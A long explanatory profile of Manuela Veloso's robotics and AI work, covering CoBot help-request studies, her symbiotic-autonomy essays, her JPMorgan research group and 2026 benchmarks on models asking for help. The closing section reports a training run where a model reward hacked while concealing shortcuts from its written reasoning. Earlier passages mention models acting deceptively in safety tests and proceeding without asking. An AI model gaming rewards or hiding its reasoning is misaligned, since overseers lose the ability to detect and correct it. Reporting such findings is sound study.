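# Manuela Veloso's public views on human-AI symbiosis and AI in finance

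## Who Manuela Veloso is and where her views are recorded

Manuela Veloso is a Portuguese computer scientist, born in 1957, who works on robotics and artificial intelligence (AI). She spent most of her career at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where she and her students built teams of soccer-playing robots and later wheeled office robots called CoBots. In July 2018 she moved to JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, to found J.P. Morgan AI Research, which she led until February 2026. In both jobs she has consistently said in public that a machine should act alone where it can, ask people for help where it cannot, and do useful work for them in return. She calls this symbiotic autonomy. She developed the idea with robots that had no arms and so could not open doors, and has since extended it to AI in general.

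### Planning, soccer and offices

Veloso came to AI through factory automation. In interview extracts published by RDP Internacional, a Portuguese public radio service, she recalls writing a master's thesis in Lisbon in the early 1980s on automating a manufacturer of refrigerators and freezers. She says it taught her that computers could help greatly with repetitive tasks. She received her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 1992 with a thesis on planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions to get from a given situation to a goal. The program in her thesis recorded the problems it had solved and adapted those solutions to similar new ones. In *Smart Moves*, a profile Carnegie Mellon published for alumni, she credits Jaime Carbonell, her supervisor, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of the field, with shaping her.

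She then turned to teams of robots that had to act in the physical world. She co-founded RoboCup, an international competition in which autonomous robots play soccer, and later presided over the federation that runs it. Her own team won the 2015 world championship in the league for small robots. According to the scores on a copy of her university home page, it scored 48 goals in six games and conceded none. This work aimed at full autonomy, and the robots could not ask people for help during a game. The CoBots, which ran errands and escorted visitors starting in 2009, moved among people who were usually willing to answer a question. In her work on them, Veloso began to treat asking for help as part of a robot's competence.

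Her standing in the field comes from this academic work. She was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, until 2014, and became head of Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department in 2016. The bibliographic page *Manuela M. Veloso* lists at least 623 papers from 1991 to 2025, and the Lisbon Academy of Sciences' *Manuela M. Veloso* credits her with supervising 48 doctoral students.

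### The bank years

American Banker's *JPMorgan recruits top academic for AI efforts* reported the appointment in 2018. Veloso was to report to the chief administrative officer of the corporate and investment bank and work with the bank's existing data analytics and quantitative research teams. The article, like other accounts of her hiring, mentions a budget of $10.8 billion, which was the bank's entire technology budget for the year. Her group's share of it is not public.

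Veloso was the group's only member when it started. By 2024 it had 115 researchers with doctorates or master's degrees, according to ThinkND's *Meet the Speaker*, a University of Notre Dame page for one of her lectures. The academy in Lisbon puts the number at 100, and Veloso has said it is more than 100. All of these figures probably come from her or the bank, but they roughly agree.

Evident, a company that ranks banks on their use of AI, provides an outside count of the group's output. It publishes an index of 50 large banks and sells memberships that give access to its full reports and databases. In the introduction to an interview with Veloso, *Why AI research really matters* (2026), Evident says JPMorgan Chase produced nearly 40% of all the AI papers from those 50 banks during her time there. According to Evident's earlier report, *The state of AI research in banking* (2025), the banks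 published 113 AI papers in 2019 and 771 in 2024. JPMorgan Chase produced 37% of the 2024 total, or about 285 papers, and Capital One, in second place, produced 14%.

The lead is large enough that modest counting errors would not overturn it. But Evident attributes papers to banks, so the 37% may include work by JPMorgan Chase employees outside Veloso's group. Evident also says it has not independently verified the information in its report, and it has a commercial interest in people believing that a bank's AI ranking matters. More importantly, a count of papers does not measure what the research did for the bank. In its introduction to the interview, Evident says much of the work fed into the bank's biggest AI successes, but it names none of them there, and neither does Veloso in her answers.

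Fortune (2024) attributed the bank's lead largely to an early start, citing its hiring of Veloso in 2018 as an example, but the article was a report on Evident's index. JPMorganChase, as the company now calls itself, has also publicised its first place in that index. The apparently separate endorsements from Evident, Fortune and the bank therefore all rest on Evident's ranking.

### Departure and after

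On 19 February 2026 Veloso announced on LinkedIn that she was stepping down, as the trade publication Risk reported in *JP Morgan AI research founder and head departs*. Another Risk article, *People*, adds that JP Morgan declined to comment and calls her exit "a related move" to the appointment of Guy Halamish, a business-side executive, to lead data and AI strategy in the corporate and investment bank. The same day, Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026) wrote in *AI remakes the org chart*, an Evident newsletter, that the bank was giving less priority to open-ended research and would move its research division into the business lines. They did not mention Veloso. The timing makes a connection plausible, but neither she nor the bank has publicly given the reorganisation as her reason for leaving.

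Since that reorganisation, Veloso has defended the kind of work to which her former employer gave lower priority. In the Evident interview, published on 15 April 2026, she called research "a vital, long-term investment for any successful business". She also advised banks without a research group to keep some commitment to academic work, for example by hiring doctoral students as summer interns. In a later conversation with Risk, *Manuela Veloso on how banks can make their AI dreams reality*, she argued for open-ended enquiry, comparing AI to electricity, whose eventual uses nobody could have imagined at the start.

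She has also continued to lecture. On 28 May 2026 she was due to speak at the Lisbon Academy of Sciences on the history of AI, its opportunities, and its weaknesses in reasoning and accuracy. The academy's announcement lists only one position for her, professor emerita at Carnegie Mellon. That title helps answer a question the Risk reporters left open, whether she would return to university life. She had joined the bank on leave from her professorship, but a notice for a February 2022 lecture already listed her as emeritus, the title of a retired professor, so she had evidently given up the post years before she left the bank.

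Many pages are out of date. Robohub's introduction to a podcast episode, *Multi-agent systems and human-AI interaction with Professor Manuela Veloso*, and the copy of her home page both still describe her as head of the bank's AI research. A statement that carries her bank title may date from any point in nearly eight years, so the title is not enough to date it.

### Symbiotic autonomy and two older ideas

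The fullest early definition of symbiosis comes from a conference paper on the CoBots, *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010). It defines a symbiotic relationship as one in which the robot performs tasks for people and the people help the robot in return. Its example is a robot that escorts a visitor through a day of meetings. The robot can plan a route for the visitor, who does not know the building. The visitor can open a door or read the sign on it for the robot, which has no arms and sometimes loses track of its position.

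The robot asks for help when an action's probability of success, p, falls below a set threshold. For opening a door or picking up a cup of coffee, p is zero, so the robot always asks. For driving down a corridor, p varies with the robot's certainty about where it is. States that the visitor would dislike, such as arriving late or having to answer yet another question, have a cost, and the robot should choose the plan that keeps the total cost low.

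Some of this dependence is permanent, so asking for help is more than a stopgap until the engineering improves. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that a robot could learn to do some of the things it asks for help with, but they do not expect any robot to be able to do everything, and a robot without arms will never lift a cup. The same is less obviously true of software, whose limits are not fixed by a body, and the argument for extending the idea from robots to AI in general has to address that difference.

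The word "symbiosis" was used in computing before the CoBots. In 1960 the American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider published an essay called "Man-Computer Symbiosis", in which he foresaw a person and a computer working closely together on mental tasks. The person would set the goals, frame the questions and judge the results, while the computer did the routine work that prepares for a decision. Veloso's version starts from the machine's shortcomings and has the machine ask a person for help, often with something as simple as holding a door. The two ideas are similar, but the 2010 paper does not cite Licklider and is no evidence that she took hers from him.

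A closer comparison is sliding autonomy, a robotics approach in which a person and a robot pass control back and forth as the task demands. For instance, a robot might assemble a structure by itself until it meets a joint it cannot fit, and then an operator takes over. Rosenthal and colleagues distinguish their idea from this one, and from a similar approach called collaborative control, because in a symbiotic relationship neither side controls or directs the other, and both benefit. In the older systems, they argue, one side helps the other without benefiting itself.

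The point about control holds if control means authority. When a lost CoBot asks a visitor to click on its location on a map, the answer changes what the robot does next, but the visitor never takes the controls. The point about benefit is weaker. The operator of an assembly robot presumably wants the structure built, and so also gains from helping. And not every helper gains in the CoBot scheme, since the robot may ask anyone near the coffee machine to hand it a cup meant for somebody else. The benefit is mutual between the robot and the people in the building as a group, but any one person may give more than they get. The word "symbiotic" tends to obscure who does the work of helping and who receives the service.

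### What each kind of source can show

Veloso's views are scattered over research papers, signed essays, interviews, talks and pages from her employer, and these do not carry equal weight.

Research papers report measurements and methods. The 2010 paper, for example, includes a trial with five visitors, enough to expose problems with the robot but not to establish how people in general respond to it. Papers are also joint work. Stephanie Rosenthal is the first author of the 2010 paper, so its wording is not Veloso's alone.

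The best sources for Veloso's own wording are the texts published under her name alone, such as the short essay that *Nature* printed in 2015 beside pieces by three other researchers. An essay shows what she believed and which reasons she chose to give, but it does not test them. Her lecture abstracts are shorter sources of the same kind, and they are useful because they recur. The abstract in *Invited Talk*, for her February 2022 lecture, gives the goal as a "seamless integration" of human and AI capabilities. The same phrase appears in *IA e Humanos* (Veloso, 2026), the abstract for her Lisbon lecture. She wrote the first while working for the bank and the second after leaving it, which is fair evidence that the aim is her own and not company language.

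Other people's reports of her talks are less exact. AIhub (2023), reporting on her lecture at that year's AAAI conference, paraphrases her as saying that a robot "(or AI system)" has a limited number of skills. The words in brackets extend the claim from robots to AI as a whole, but it is unclear from the paraphrase whether Veloso or the reporter added them.

In interviews she answers questions she did not choose, but her answers are edited before publication. Evident, for example, states that it edited its conversation with her for length and clarity. A bank executive also speaks with colleagues, clients and regulators listening, and may leave out failed projects, disputes over a system's safety or doubts about the firm's plans. Her silence on such matters between 2018 and early 2026 is therefore weak evidence that she had no worries. Her many interviews from before 2018 do not have this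 problem. Of the eight talks and media appearances in the news list on her home page, seven date from 2012 to 2016, including a 2016 interview with *The Verge* on humans and AI becoming inseparable. The think tank ITIF also lists her for a June 2015 event on the supposed dangers of super-intelligent computers.

J.P. Morgan's pages about Veloso are reliable for her titles and honours, and for how the bank wished to present her. The Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research and had Veloso on its council, passed on the bank's 2018 press release, which said her group was intended to find further opportunities for machine learning across the business. The bank's profile of her lists "Symbiotic Human-Robot Autonomy" among her recent interests, so the idea remained part of how she described her work after she left robotics. The list is not evidence of whether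 anyone at the bank built a system based on that idea.

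## What the CoBot robot studies measured

Most of the measurements of symbiotic autonomy come from CoBot papers published between 2010 and 2016. These papers report how often a robot asked for help, how long it waited and whether asking saved time, but they contain much less about the people who answered.

### The asking rule

Rosenthal and colleagues gave CoBot a rule to ask for help when its chance of success, p, is below a threshold. The robot doesn't need to calculate p for doors, where it is always zero, but for driving it has to calculate p from the uncertainty in its position estimate.

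In 2010 CoBot estimated its position from the strength of the building's wifi signals, using a particle filter. The filter tracks many possible positions, called particles, and favours those that fit the latest readings. The program then takes the weighted average of the best cluster of particles as the robot's position. For any destination, a route planner works out the right next move from each point on the map, such as driving down the corridor or taking the next turning.

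This can go wrong in two ways. The particles in the best cluster may lie too far apart for their average to mean much. Or they may straddle a junction, so that some of them call for a turn and others for driving on. There is a formula for each problem. The first uses D, the spread of the cluster (its weighted standard deviation), and T, the largest spread the researchers would tolerate, which they set at 200 cm:

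p₁ = 1 − D / (2T) if D ≤ T, and p₁ = 0 if D > T

With a spread of 80 cm, p₁ is 0.8. It falls to 0.5 as the spread reaches two metres, and beyond that it drops to zero. The threshold is 0.5, so the robot counts its position as too uncertain whenever the spread exceeds two metres. The second formula takes the largest share of the cluster that agrees on the next move:

p₂ = the maximum, over all moves n, of |Pₙ| / |P\*|

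Here P\* is the whole cluster and Pₙ is the part of it for which the planner prescribes move n. If the planner prescribes driving on for 95 of 100 particles and turning for the other five, p₂ is 0.95. The threshold is 1, so a different move for even one particle counts as a conflict.

In practice, both numbers serve as warnings, and neither is a measured probability. Rosenthal and colleagues do not report checking whether the robot succeeded about 80% of the time when p₁ was 0.8. They designed p₁ to cross 0.5 exactly at the two-metre limit, so the formula restates that limit on a scale from 0 to 1.

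The two warnings allow four rules for when CoBot asks for help: when the spread is too large, when the next moves conflict, when either is true, or only when both are. CoBot applies the chosen rule before each move. If it asks, the visitor clicks on the robot's location on a map, and the program replaces the old particles with new ones scattered around the click to allow for human error. If it does not ask, it replans. With one warning it can replan while driving, but with both it has to stop and collect wifi readings until the spread shrinks, so the fourth rule has CoBot ask only when it would otherwise have to stop.

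### Twelve meetings and five visitors

To compare the rules, the researchers sent CoBot through a schedule of twelve meetings on one floor, a drive of 818 metres. They also ran the schedule with no questions.

| Rule | Questions | Median spread (cm) | Driving (s) | Waiting for answers (s) | Driving plus waiting (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 81 | 1,666 | 0 | 1,666 |
| Ask if both warnings are on | 8 | 75 | 1,547 | 64 | 1,611 |
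| Ask if the spread is too large | 25 | 65 | 1,523 | 200 | 1,723 |
| Ask if the next moves conflict | 38 | 72 | 1,495 | 304 | 1,799 |
| Ask if either warning is on | 62 | 64 | 1,511 | 496 | 2,007 |

Every rule for when to ask for help shortened CoBot's driving, mainly because the robot overshot fewer rooms and junctions and backtracked less. But waiting for answers offset most or all of that saving. Including stops for replanning, CoBot finished in 1,692 seconds without asking and in 1,653 seconds under the strictest rule. Under the three looser rules, it took longer than it did without asking, even before counting any replanning stops.

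The strictest rule saved 39 seconds, or about 2%. Questions took an average of 8 seconds each under all four rules, which suggests the figure is more likely a standard allowance than a record of how quickly people answered. The strictest rule saved about 5 seconds for each of its eight questions, so it would have broken even if answers had taken about 13 seconds each. Under the loosest rule, the break-even time is at most 3 seconds. Extra questions saved less and less time because the robot was asking in places where it could have worked out its position while moving. In hallways, where nearly all the plausible positions call for the same move, it asked 19 times under the loosest rule and never under the strictest.

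Rosenthal and colleagues give one figure for each rule and don't report how much it varied between runs. A difference of 39 seconds in almost half an hour could easily be chance. The gap between 8 questions and 62 is much harder to explain by chance, and it is the more useful result, because a robot that asks whenever it has a doubt can be slower than one that never asks.

The researchers then invited five people who had never been in the building to follow CoBot through four meetings. Each had to ask it at least once for a drink and for information about a host. All five reached their meetings and answered the robot's questions, and four said they would use it again. But on a scale from −2 (too many requests for help) to 2 (too few), four gave negative ratings and one gave a neutral zero. The visitor who would not use it again gave −2 and said he would change his mind if it asked for help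 less often.

The trial was small and did not compare the robot with one that never asked questions, or with a paper map. Still, the ratings captured annoyance, which the timings did not measure. The visitors received nearly the same number of questions but disagreed about how annoying the questions were, so Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that the robot should assign each person a separate value for how much being asked bothers them.

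### Two weeks in the building

In 2010 CoBot depended on visitors to tell it where it was, but by 2012 better sensors and algorithms had removed that need. The newer robot, CoBot-2, had a depth camera and a laser rangefinder, and *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, by Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, describes its localization and navigation as fully autonomous.

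CoBot-2 still needed people's help to change floors. It asked someone to press the call button, say which lift had arrived, hold the door, press the button for the right floor and announce the arrival. It did not use a threshold to decide when to ask, because the route planner marked the lifts in advance as places to stop for help. If somebody named the wrong floor, the robot detected the error from a ceiling marker after leaving the lift and asked for another ride. To reduce this dependence on people, the researchers had tested a program that read the floor number from the display inside the lift.

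For two weeks, CoBot-2 worked two hours every weekday on the upper four floors of the building. More than 100 occupants registered to use it. It covered 8.7 km and completed 140 tasks: 56 spoken messages, 52 trips to a room, 29 deliveries of objects and 3 escorts. Of the 140 tasks, 66 involved a lift. People sent printouts, USB sticks, snacks, and money they owed to colleagues.

The work took 9 hours 13 minutes. CoBot-2 spent 6 hours 17 minutes driving and 36 minutes waiting for people to get out of its way. It waited another 1 hour 2 minutes for help with lifts, and 1 hour 18 minutes for people to load it, unload it or confirm that it could leave. Waiting for help took 2 hours 20 minutes in all, a quarter of the total time, or an average of one minute per task. Some of the lift time was presumably the wait any passenger would have.

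The count of 140 may include errands that nobody acknowledged, because CoBot-2 marked a task as complete and moved on if nobody pressed the button to confirm that it had ended. After five minutes without help, the robot emailed the research group. Veloso and colleagues write that occupants typically helped before this was necessary, but do not say how many emails it sent.

Veloso and her co-authors take the results as support for their model, in which people help the robot so that it is available to do things for them. The deployment is good evidence that people helped, but it gives little indication of why. Occupants who had never booked a task, and so had no errand of their own at stake, also held the lift for the robot. They were taking the lift anyway, so pressing a button took almost no effort. The robot was also a novelty, and in the first days people followed it around to see where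 it was going. These people were colleagues in a university building, and if they had all ignored the robot, the result would usually have been a delay to a minor task, such as delivering a printout.

One of four papers that Veloso attached to a workshop talk, *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (2017), describes how a robot can look for someone to press a lift button instead of only waiting at the lift for help. The robot first asks anyone at the lift. If that fails, it chooses among people in nearby offices based on how far they would have to walk, how likely they are to be busy, and how recently and how often it has already asked them. With this method, the robot completed tasks four minutes faster on average than when it only waited at the lift. This figure does not include the time of anyone who left a desk to press the button.

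### A thousand kilometres

The CoBots reached a combined distance of 1,000 km on 18 November 2014, after three years of operation. In *Carnegie Mellon's CoBot Robots Reach 1,000-Kilometer Milestone of Autonomous Operation*, Spice (2014) called this a first for indoor autonomous robots and counted three CoBots. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues counted four in *CoBots*, an overview published the following year.

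Veloso described the record to Spice as a celebration of localization and navigation, and credited the algorithms in the doctoral thesis of her student Joydeep Biswas. Biswas and Veloso later used the data in *The 1,000-km challenge* (2016) to evaluate how accurately and robustly the robots located themselves. They noted that such long real-world deployments are rare, which is a fair reason to value the record even though it was not an experiment on help requests.

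The 2015 overview, which Veloso also attached to her workshop talk, reports that the robots travelled an average of 4.79 km between operator interventions with the older localization method and 8.13 km with Biswas's new one. At these rates, operators would intervene about 120 to 210 times in 1,000 km. The improvement was greatest on a floor with an open atrium and movable furniture, where the average rose from 0.62 to 4.42 km. These figures are consistent with Veloso's statement to Spice that the robots had "operated without a single incident", since she was talking about collisions and similar accidents. But they do mean that the robots needed help from operators every few kilometres, as well as from lift passengers.

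### Verbalization

When a robot drives around unsupervised, people wonder what it has been doing. To address this, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, proposed verbalization, a spoken or written counterpart to visualization in which the robot narrates its route in plain English. The narrative has three settings because listeners want different things from it.

Abstraction determines the robot's vocabulary, from map coordinates at the lowest of four levels to the names of rooms, corridors and landmarks at the highest. Specificity determines the amount of detail, from a general picture to a summary of each floor to an account of every leg. Locality determines whether the robot describes the whole route, one region such as a floor, or the surroundings of a single place. The program labels the route with landmarks, selects the part the listener wants, divides it into segments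 and fills in a sentence template for each. One short result reads, "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

The researchers generated narratives for 24 random routes at all 36 combinations of settings, 864 in total, and counted the words. According to the full paper, which is also attached to Veloso's talk, detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words depending on the other settings, while summaries averaged 14 to 21 and general pictures 10 to 18. The test confirmed that the settings change the output, but nobody was asked to read the narratives, so it could not show whether they helped anyone understand the robot.

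The method also doesn't fully address one of the paper's motivating examples, an office worker who wants to know why the robot is late. The templates contain only places, distances, turns and times. The worker can learn from them where the robot went, which a person could check against its logs, but not why it was delayed. A narrative of a trip between floors will include the words "I took the elevator" without mentioning the person who pressed the button.

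For a follow-up in the same collection, Perera, Selvaraj, Rosenthal and Veloso gathered 2,400 typed requests from 100 people online and trained a program to recognise which setting a request referred to and in which direction to change it. The program was correct for about 73% of requests like these. Seven people then tried it with CoBot's narratives, making 84 requests for a revised version. The program identified the intended change in 46 of them, or 55%. The participants judged that 40 of the new narratives matched what they expected and that another 12 almost did. The paper reports a more lenient success rate of 64%, which includes eight narratives that the participants had rejected.

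### Later robots that ask for help

CoBot's rule uses only the robot's own uncertainty and assumes that whoever answers will be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a rule without this assumption. It learned from records of simulated missions to estimate how much progress a robot would make alone and with a person's help, and to ask when help was likely to make a difference.

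Twenty participants then supervised a real four-legged robot exploring an outdoor site, while also checking the labels it put on objects. A fixed rule alerted them when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10, and they received 17.0 alerts per ten-minute session. With the learned rule they received 10.7, the robot explored 678 square metres instead of 596, and the participants reported a lower workload. Their trust in the robot did not change significantly. The study does not directly test the 2010 formulas, because its fixed rule reacts to a robot that is already in trouble, whereas CoBot's rule checks before a move. The results are consistent with the 2010 finding that fewer, better-chosen questions can get more done.

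Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied helpers who were less well placed to help than CoBot's colleagues. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, they gave people written help requests in a browser game. Players succeeded 76.2% of the time when they had reference information, such as the names of the robot's parts, and 47.9% of the time without it. CoBot mostly avoided this problem by asking for things everybody knows how to do.

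Strangers may also be less patient. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024), 24 people on a virtual street met a delivery robot that needed them to step aside, press the button at a crossing or push it free. The participants found spoken requests, the kind CoBot used, less polite and more uncomfortable than the alternatives. They were more willing to help when the request was turned into a small game, especially if the job took physical effort.

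CoBot's designers knew that it had no arms and could write p = 0 into the program, but many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Nobody can list in advance everything such a model will get wrong. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, point out that these models have no built-in way to signal that they are about to fail. They trained a separate program to detect trouble from changes in the model's uncertainty as it produces each movement.

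When an expert had labelled every step of the training examples, this program called for help in 47% of the steps in failed attempts and 5% of those in successful ones. When the labels showed only whether a whole attempt had failed, it called for help in about 11% of the steps in failed attempts, no better than a simple cut-off on uncertainty. The program therefore learned when to ask only if people had already marked the steps where the robot needed help.

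*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared a robot model that asked an expert when a trained predictor rated its next action as uncertain with a version that asked just as often but at random moments. The first performed better. The 2010 CoBot study had no random version, so some of CoBot's shorter driving time may have come from having its position corrected occasionally, regardless of when it asked.

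## What she says about people and AI depending on each other

Between 2014 and 2021, Veloso generalized from the CoBots' requests for help to the claim that people and intelligent systems will need each other. She made this claim in interviews and in one signed essay, and the balance she described between the two sides changed over time.

### How the robots came to ask

Veloso gave an early account of the idea in Will Knight's November 2014 article for MIT Technology Review. She told him that it was very hard to program a robot, even one with arms, to understand any speech or grab any object. She had therefore decided that to be fully autonomous, her robots had to be "in an 'asking for help' mode". She meant that a robot could finish its errand without an operator because it could ask people nearby for help. She also said she was "100 percent sure" that people would already have robots at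 home if they embraced robots with limitations.

She has since told the story differently. *Humanity and AI will be inseparable*, Brandom's (2016) interview for The Verge, quotes her calling it "kind of a discovery for us". In JPMorgan Chase's *Head of AI research sees a collaborative future*, a profile from about 2021, she says the robots kept encountering closed doors, lift buttons and speech they could not understand, "and then one day I decided" that more arms or better language technology would not solve the problem. She called the limitations "intrinsic".

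The reason changed between the first version and the last. Something that was very hard to program in 2014 may become easy ten years later, whereas an intrinsic limitation remains. Language technology has improved enormously since then, and speech has diminished most among the obstacles she listed, while the physical ones have diminished less. According to Axios' *Robots learn to ask humans for help* (2026), delivery robots still cannot open doors or press lift buttons, and Serve Robotics, which has 2,000 of them in 20 cities, is developing a talking model that can ask people for help.

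### The 2017 essay

Her fullest statement under her own name is the essay *Developing The Perfect 'Imperfect' AI System* (Veloso, 2017), which General Electric republished from BRINK News, a business site. It repeats much of the Verge interview from three months before, so the two texts are closer to a single statement than to two separate ones. Brandom's introduction to the interview describes people and intelligent systems as "inseparable, bound together in a continual exchange of information and goals", and the essay uses almost the same words. Either writer may have taken the phrase from the other.

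In the essay, Veloso mainly argues that a system should recognise what is "outside of the boundary of its capability" and raise an alert. Her examples differ considerably in difficulty. A robot asked to look for keys should report that it sees nothing likely to be a set of keys, but that they may still be there. That takes a probability and a threshold, much like CoBot's rule for its position. An AI system stuck on a medical diagnosis should name the fact it lacks, such as how a treatment interacts with a certain chemical. It would have to work out which missing fact would change its answer, and no CoBot did anything similar.

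She also argues that people must be able to ask an AI system for its reasons. Suppose you ask a system to compare cars overnight, and in the morning it recommends a panda. You should be able to find out why it chose a panda over a Porsche, so that you can correct the system or confirm its choice. Anybody can see that an animal is the wrong answer, but a buyer would have no reason to question a plausible but unsuitable car, and a fluent explanation could make that mistake more convincing. The essay also accepts machines that can "review how they arrived at" a decision as an alternative to explaining it. A record of the steps would meet that condition even if the machine were bad at explaining its decisions.

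Her boldest claim is that "AI systems will need humans just as much as humans need AI". Her reason is that AI systems "will probably never be able to do it all", and in the interview she compared their limits to her own accent and squash game. But such limits imply only that every system will sometimes need help from something. In the same interview she listed the possible sources of help as information on the web, other AI systems, people nearby and people at a distance. A system that gets its help from another AI system fits her description without needing a person.

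To show that AI's limits create a need for people, she would have to identify something that only people can supply. One of her examples from the interview comes close. A route planner lacks information about whether the driver is in a hurry, or loves orchids and would happily take a detour to see some. It is up to the driver to state these wishes, since even a more capable planner, which might predict them better, could still be wrong. This is a stronger basis for mutual need than missing arms or poor hearing, although it does not make the need equal on both sides.

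The essay spends half a sentence on the danger of AI, dismissing the "dystopian, Hollywood-infused notion of AI systems going rogue" before turning to symbiosis. Veloso came closer to giving a reason in the interview, when Brandom asked whether she worried about AI outpacing human intelligence. She called herself "a complete optimist", said that people had invented the technology and could choose to use it well, and recommended investing in education. Her answer addresses the fear that people will misuse AI, but not the possibility that a system will do something none of its makers intended. However, the essay does list compliance with instructions among the conditions for trusting a machine with decisions.

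Her dismissal looks worse now than when she made it. Krueger (2026) took the opposite view in the title of a Fortune commentary, *Rogue AI is already here*. In *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?*, Goncalves De Oliviera urges scepticism about the "rogue" narrative but reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic behaved unexpectedly, and at times deceptively, in controlled safety tests. He says this once largely theoretical issue is now a practical one for businesses. By 2026 Veloso herself was warning about AI agents.

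### From helping robots to consulting AI

In the 2010 paper the robot asks the person for help, while in the profile of about 2021 Veloso expects that "we will be always asking for assistance from AI". She says this is because people have accumulated too much data to handle on their own, in everything from financial advice to sorting the photos on a phone. She also says that people who use AI to make decisions will be more trustworthy.

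This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. Visitors could already ask a CoBot for a drink, and in 2016 she imagined people asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to compare health insurance plans or schools while they slept. NYU Tandon's *Modern artificial intelligence* reports that in a talk in about 2019 she still said AI systems would not be "in the business of doing it all" and should collaborate with people and other robots.

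AIhub reports that Veloso ended her 2023 lecture with a plan for what she called AI-first architecture. For every task, one first asks whether AI could do all or part of it. If so, researchers develop the algorithms, and if not, a person carries on doing the task. As the algorithms improve, AI takes on more tasks and harder ones, leaving people only what it cannot yet do. That is difficult to reconcile with people and AI needing each other equally, unless some tasks stay with people for a reason other than AI's inability to do them. AIhub mentions no such reason.

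Her later appearances continue the theme but add little to the argument. ThinkND's *Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction* (2024) announces a talk of that title at Notre Dame on 10 May 2024. ThinkND notes that ChatGPT wrote the description, so it is no guide to her views. AIhub's *Generations in Dialogue* (2025) lists the topics of the first episode of the AAAI's podcast, which include "AI to assist humans" and her excitement about connecting human knowledge with computers.

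### Do language models know when to ask?

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the essay's main requirement in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 tasks, half writing database queries and half repairing software, and introduced three to five flaws into the instructions for each. Each flaw was a missing value that the task needed, an ambiguous request, or a contradiction between two instructions. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" in a race without defining "quick". The model being tested could question a simulated colleague, played by another language model, which supplied the missing information only if the question was about one of the flaws.

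The researchers scored the questions in two ways. Recall, R, is the share of the gaps that the model's questions resolved. Precision, P, is the share of its questions that were about a gap. They combined the two as

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is low if either number is low. With five gaps, a model that resolves four of them by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, and scores 14.5%. The formula therefore penalises the over-asking that slowed CoBot down in 2010.

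| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Queries | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Queries | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Queries | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Queries | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
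| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The fall in the share of tasks solved makes the models look worse at asking questions than they were, because an attempt could succeed only if the model resolved every gap. If a model had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. Recall is the fairer measure, but it was still poor. On software tasks, every model missed more than 60% of the gaps. The two GPT models mostly failed by not asking, since more than half of the questions they asked were relevant.

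Many of the gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6's recall on query tasks fell from 61% to 11% when it had the task description but no access to the database. A CoBot's route planner determined before the robot set off that it would need help at the lift. But a software agent often has to get partway through a job before it can find out what information it lacks, and by then it may already have made a wrong assumption.

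These four models have since had successors, but a newer benchmark points to a related weakness. *DelegationBench* (October 2026) uses 156 scenarios to compare how models judge a proposed action with what they do when acting themselves. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging, so a model can apparently recognise that it should ask and then go ahead without asking. Three computer science students labelled when a model ought to ask, so the benchmark's standard of good judgement is open to dispute. The difference between judging and acting is harder to dismiss, because it comes from comparing each model with itself.

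Veloso's best reply is that she was describing how AI should be built. The essay says that recognising limits "has to be" part of the algorithm, and products that fail to meet a design requirement don't refute it. There is also evidence that developers could meet it. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, using a reward based on Ask-F1. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. CoBot suggests a second way, because its check was a separate step in the program. A developer could put a similar check around a language model instead of relying on the model to act on its own uncertainty, although the check would still need a good estimate of when the model is likely to be wrong.

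### Does a model's reasoning explain its answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this helps the buyer with the panda only if the text reflects how the model reached the answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the two did not match. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. It concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from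 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

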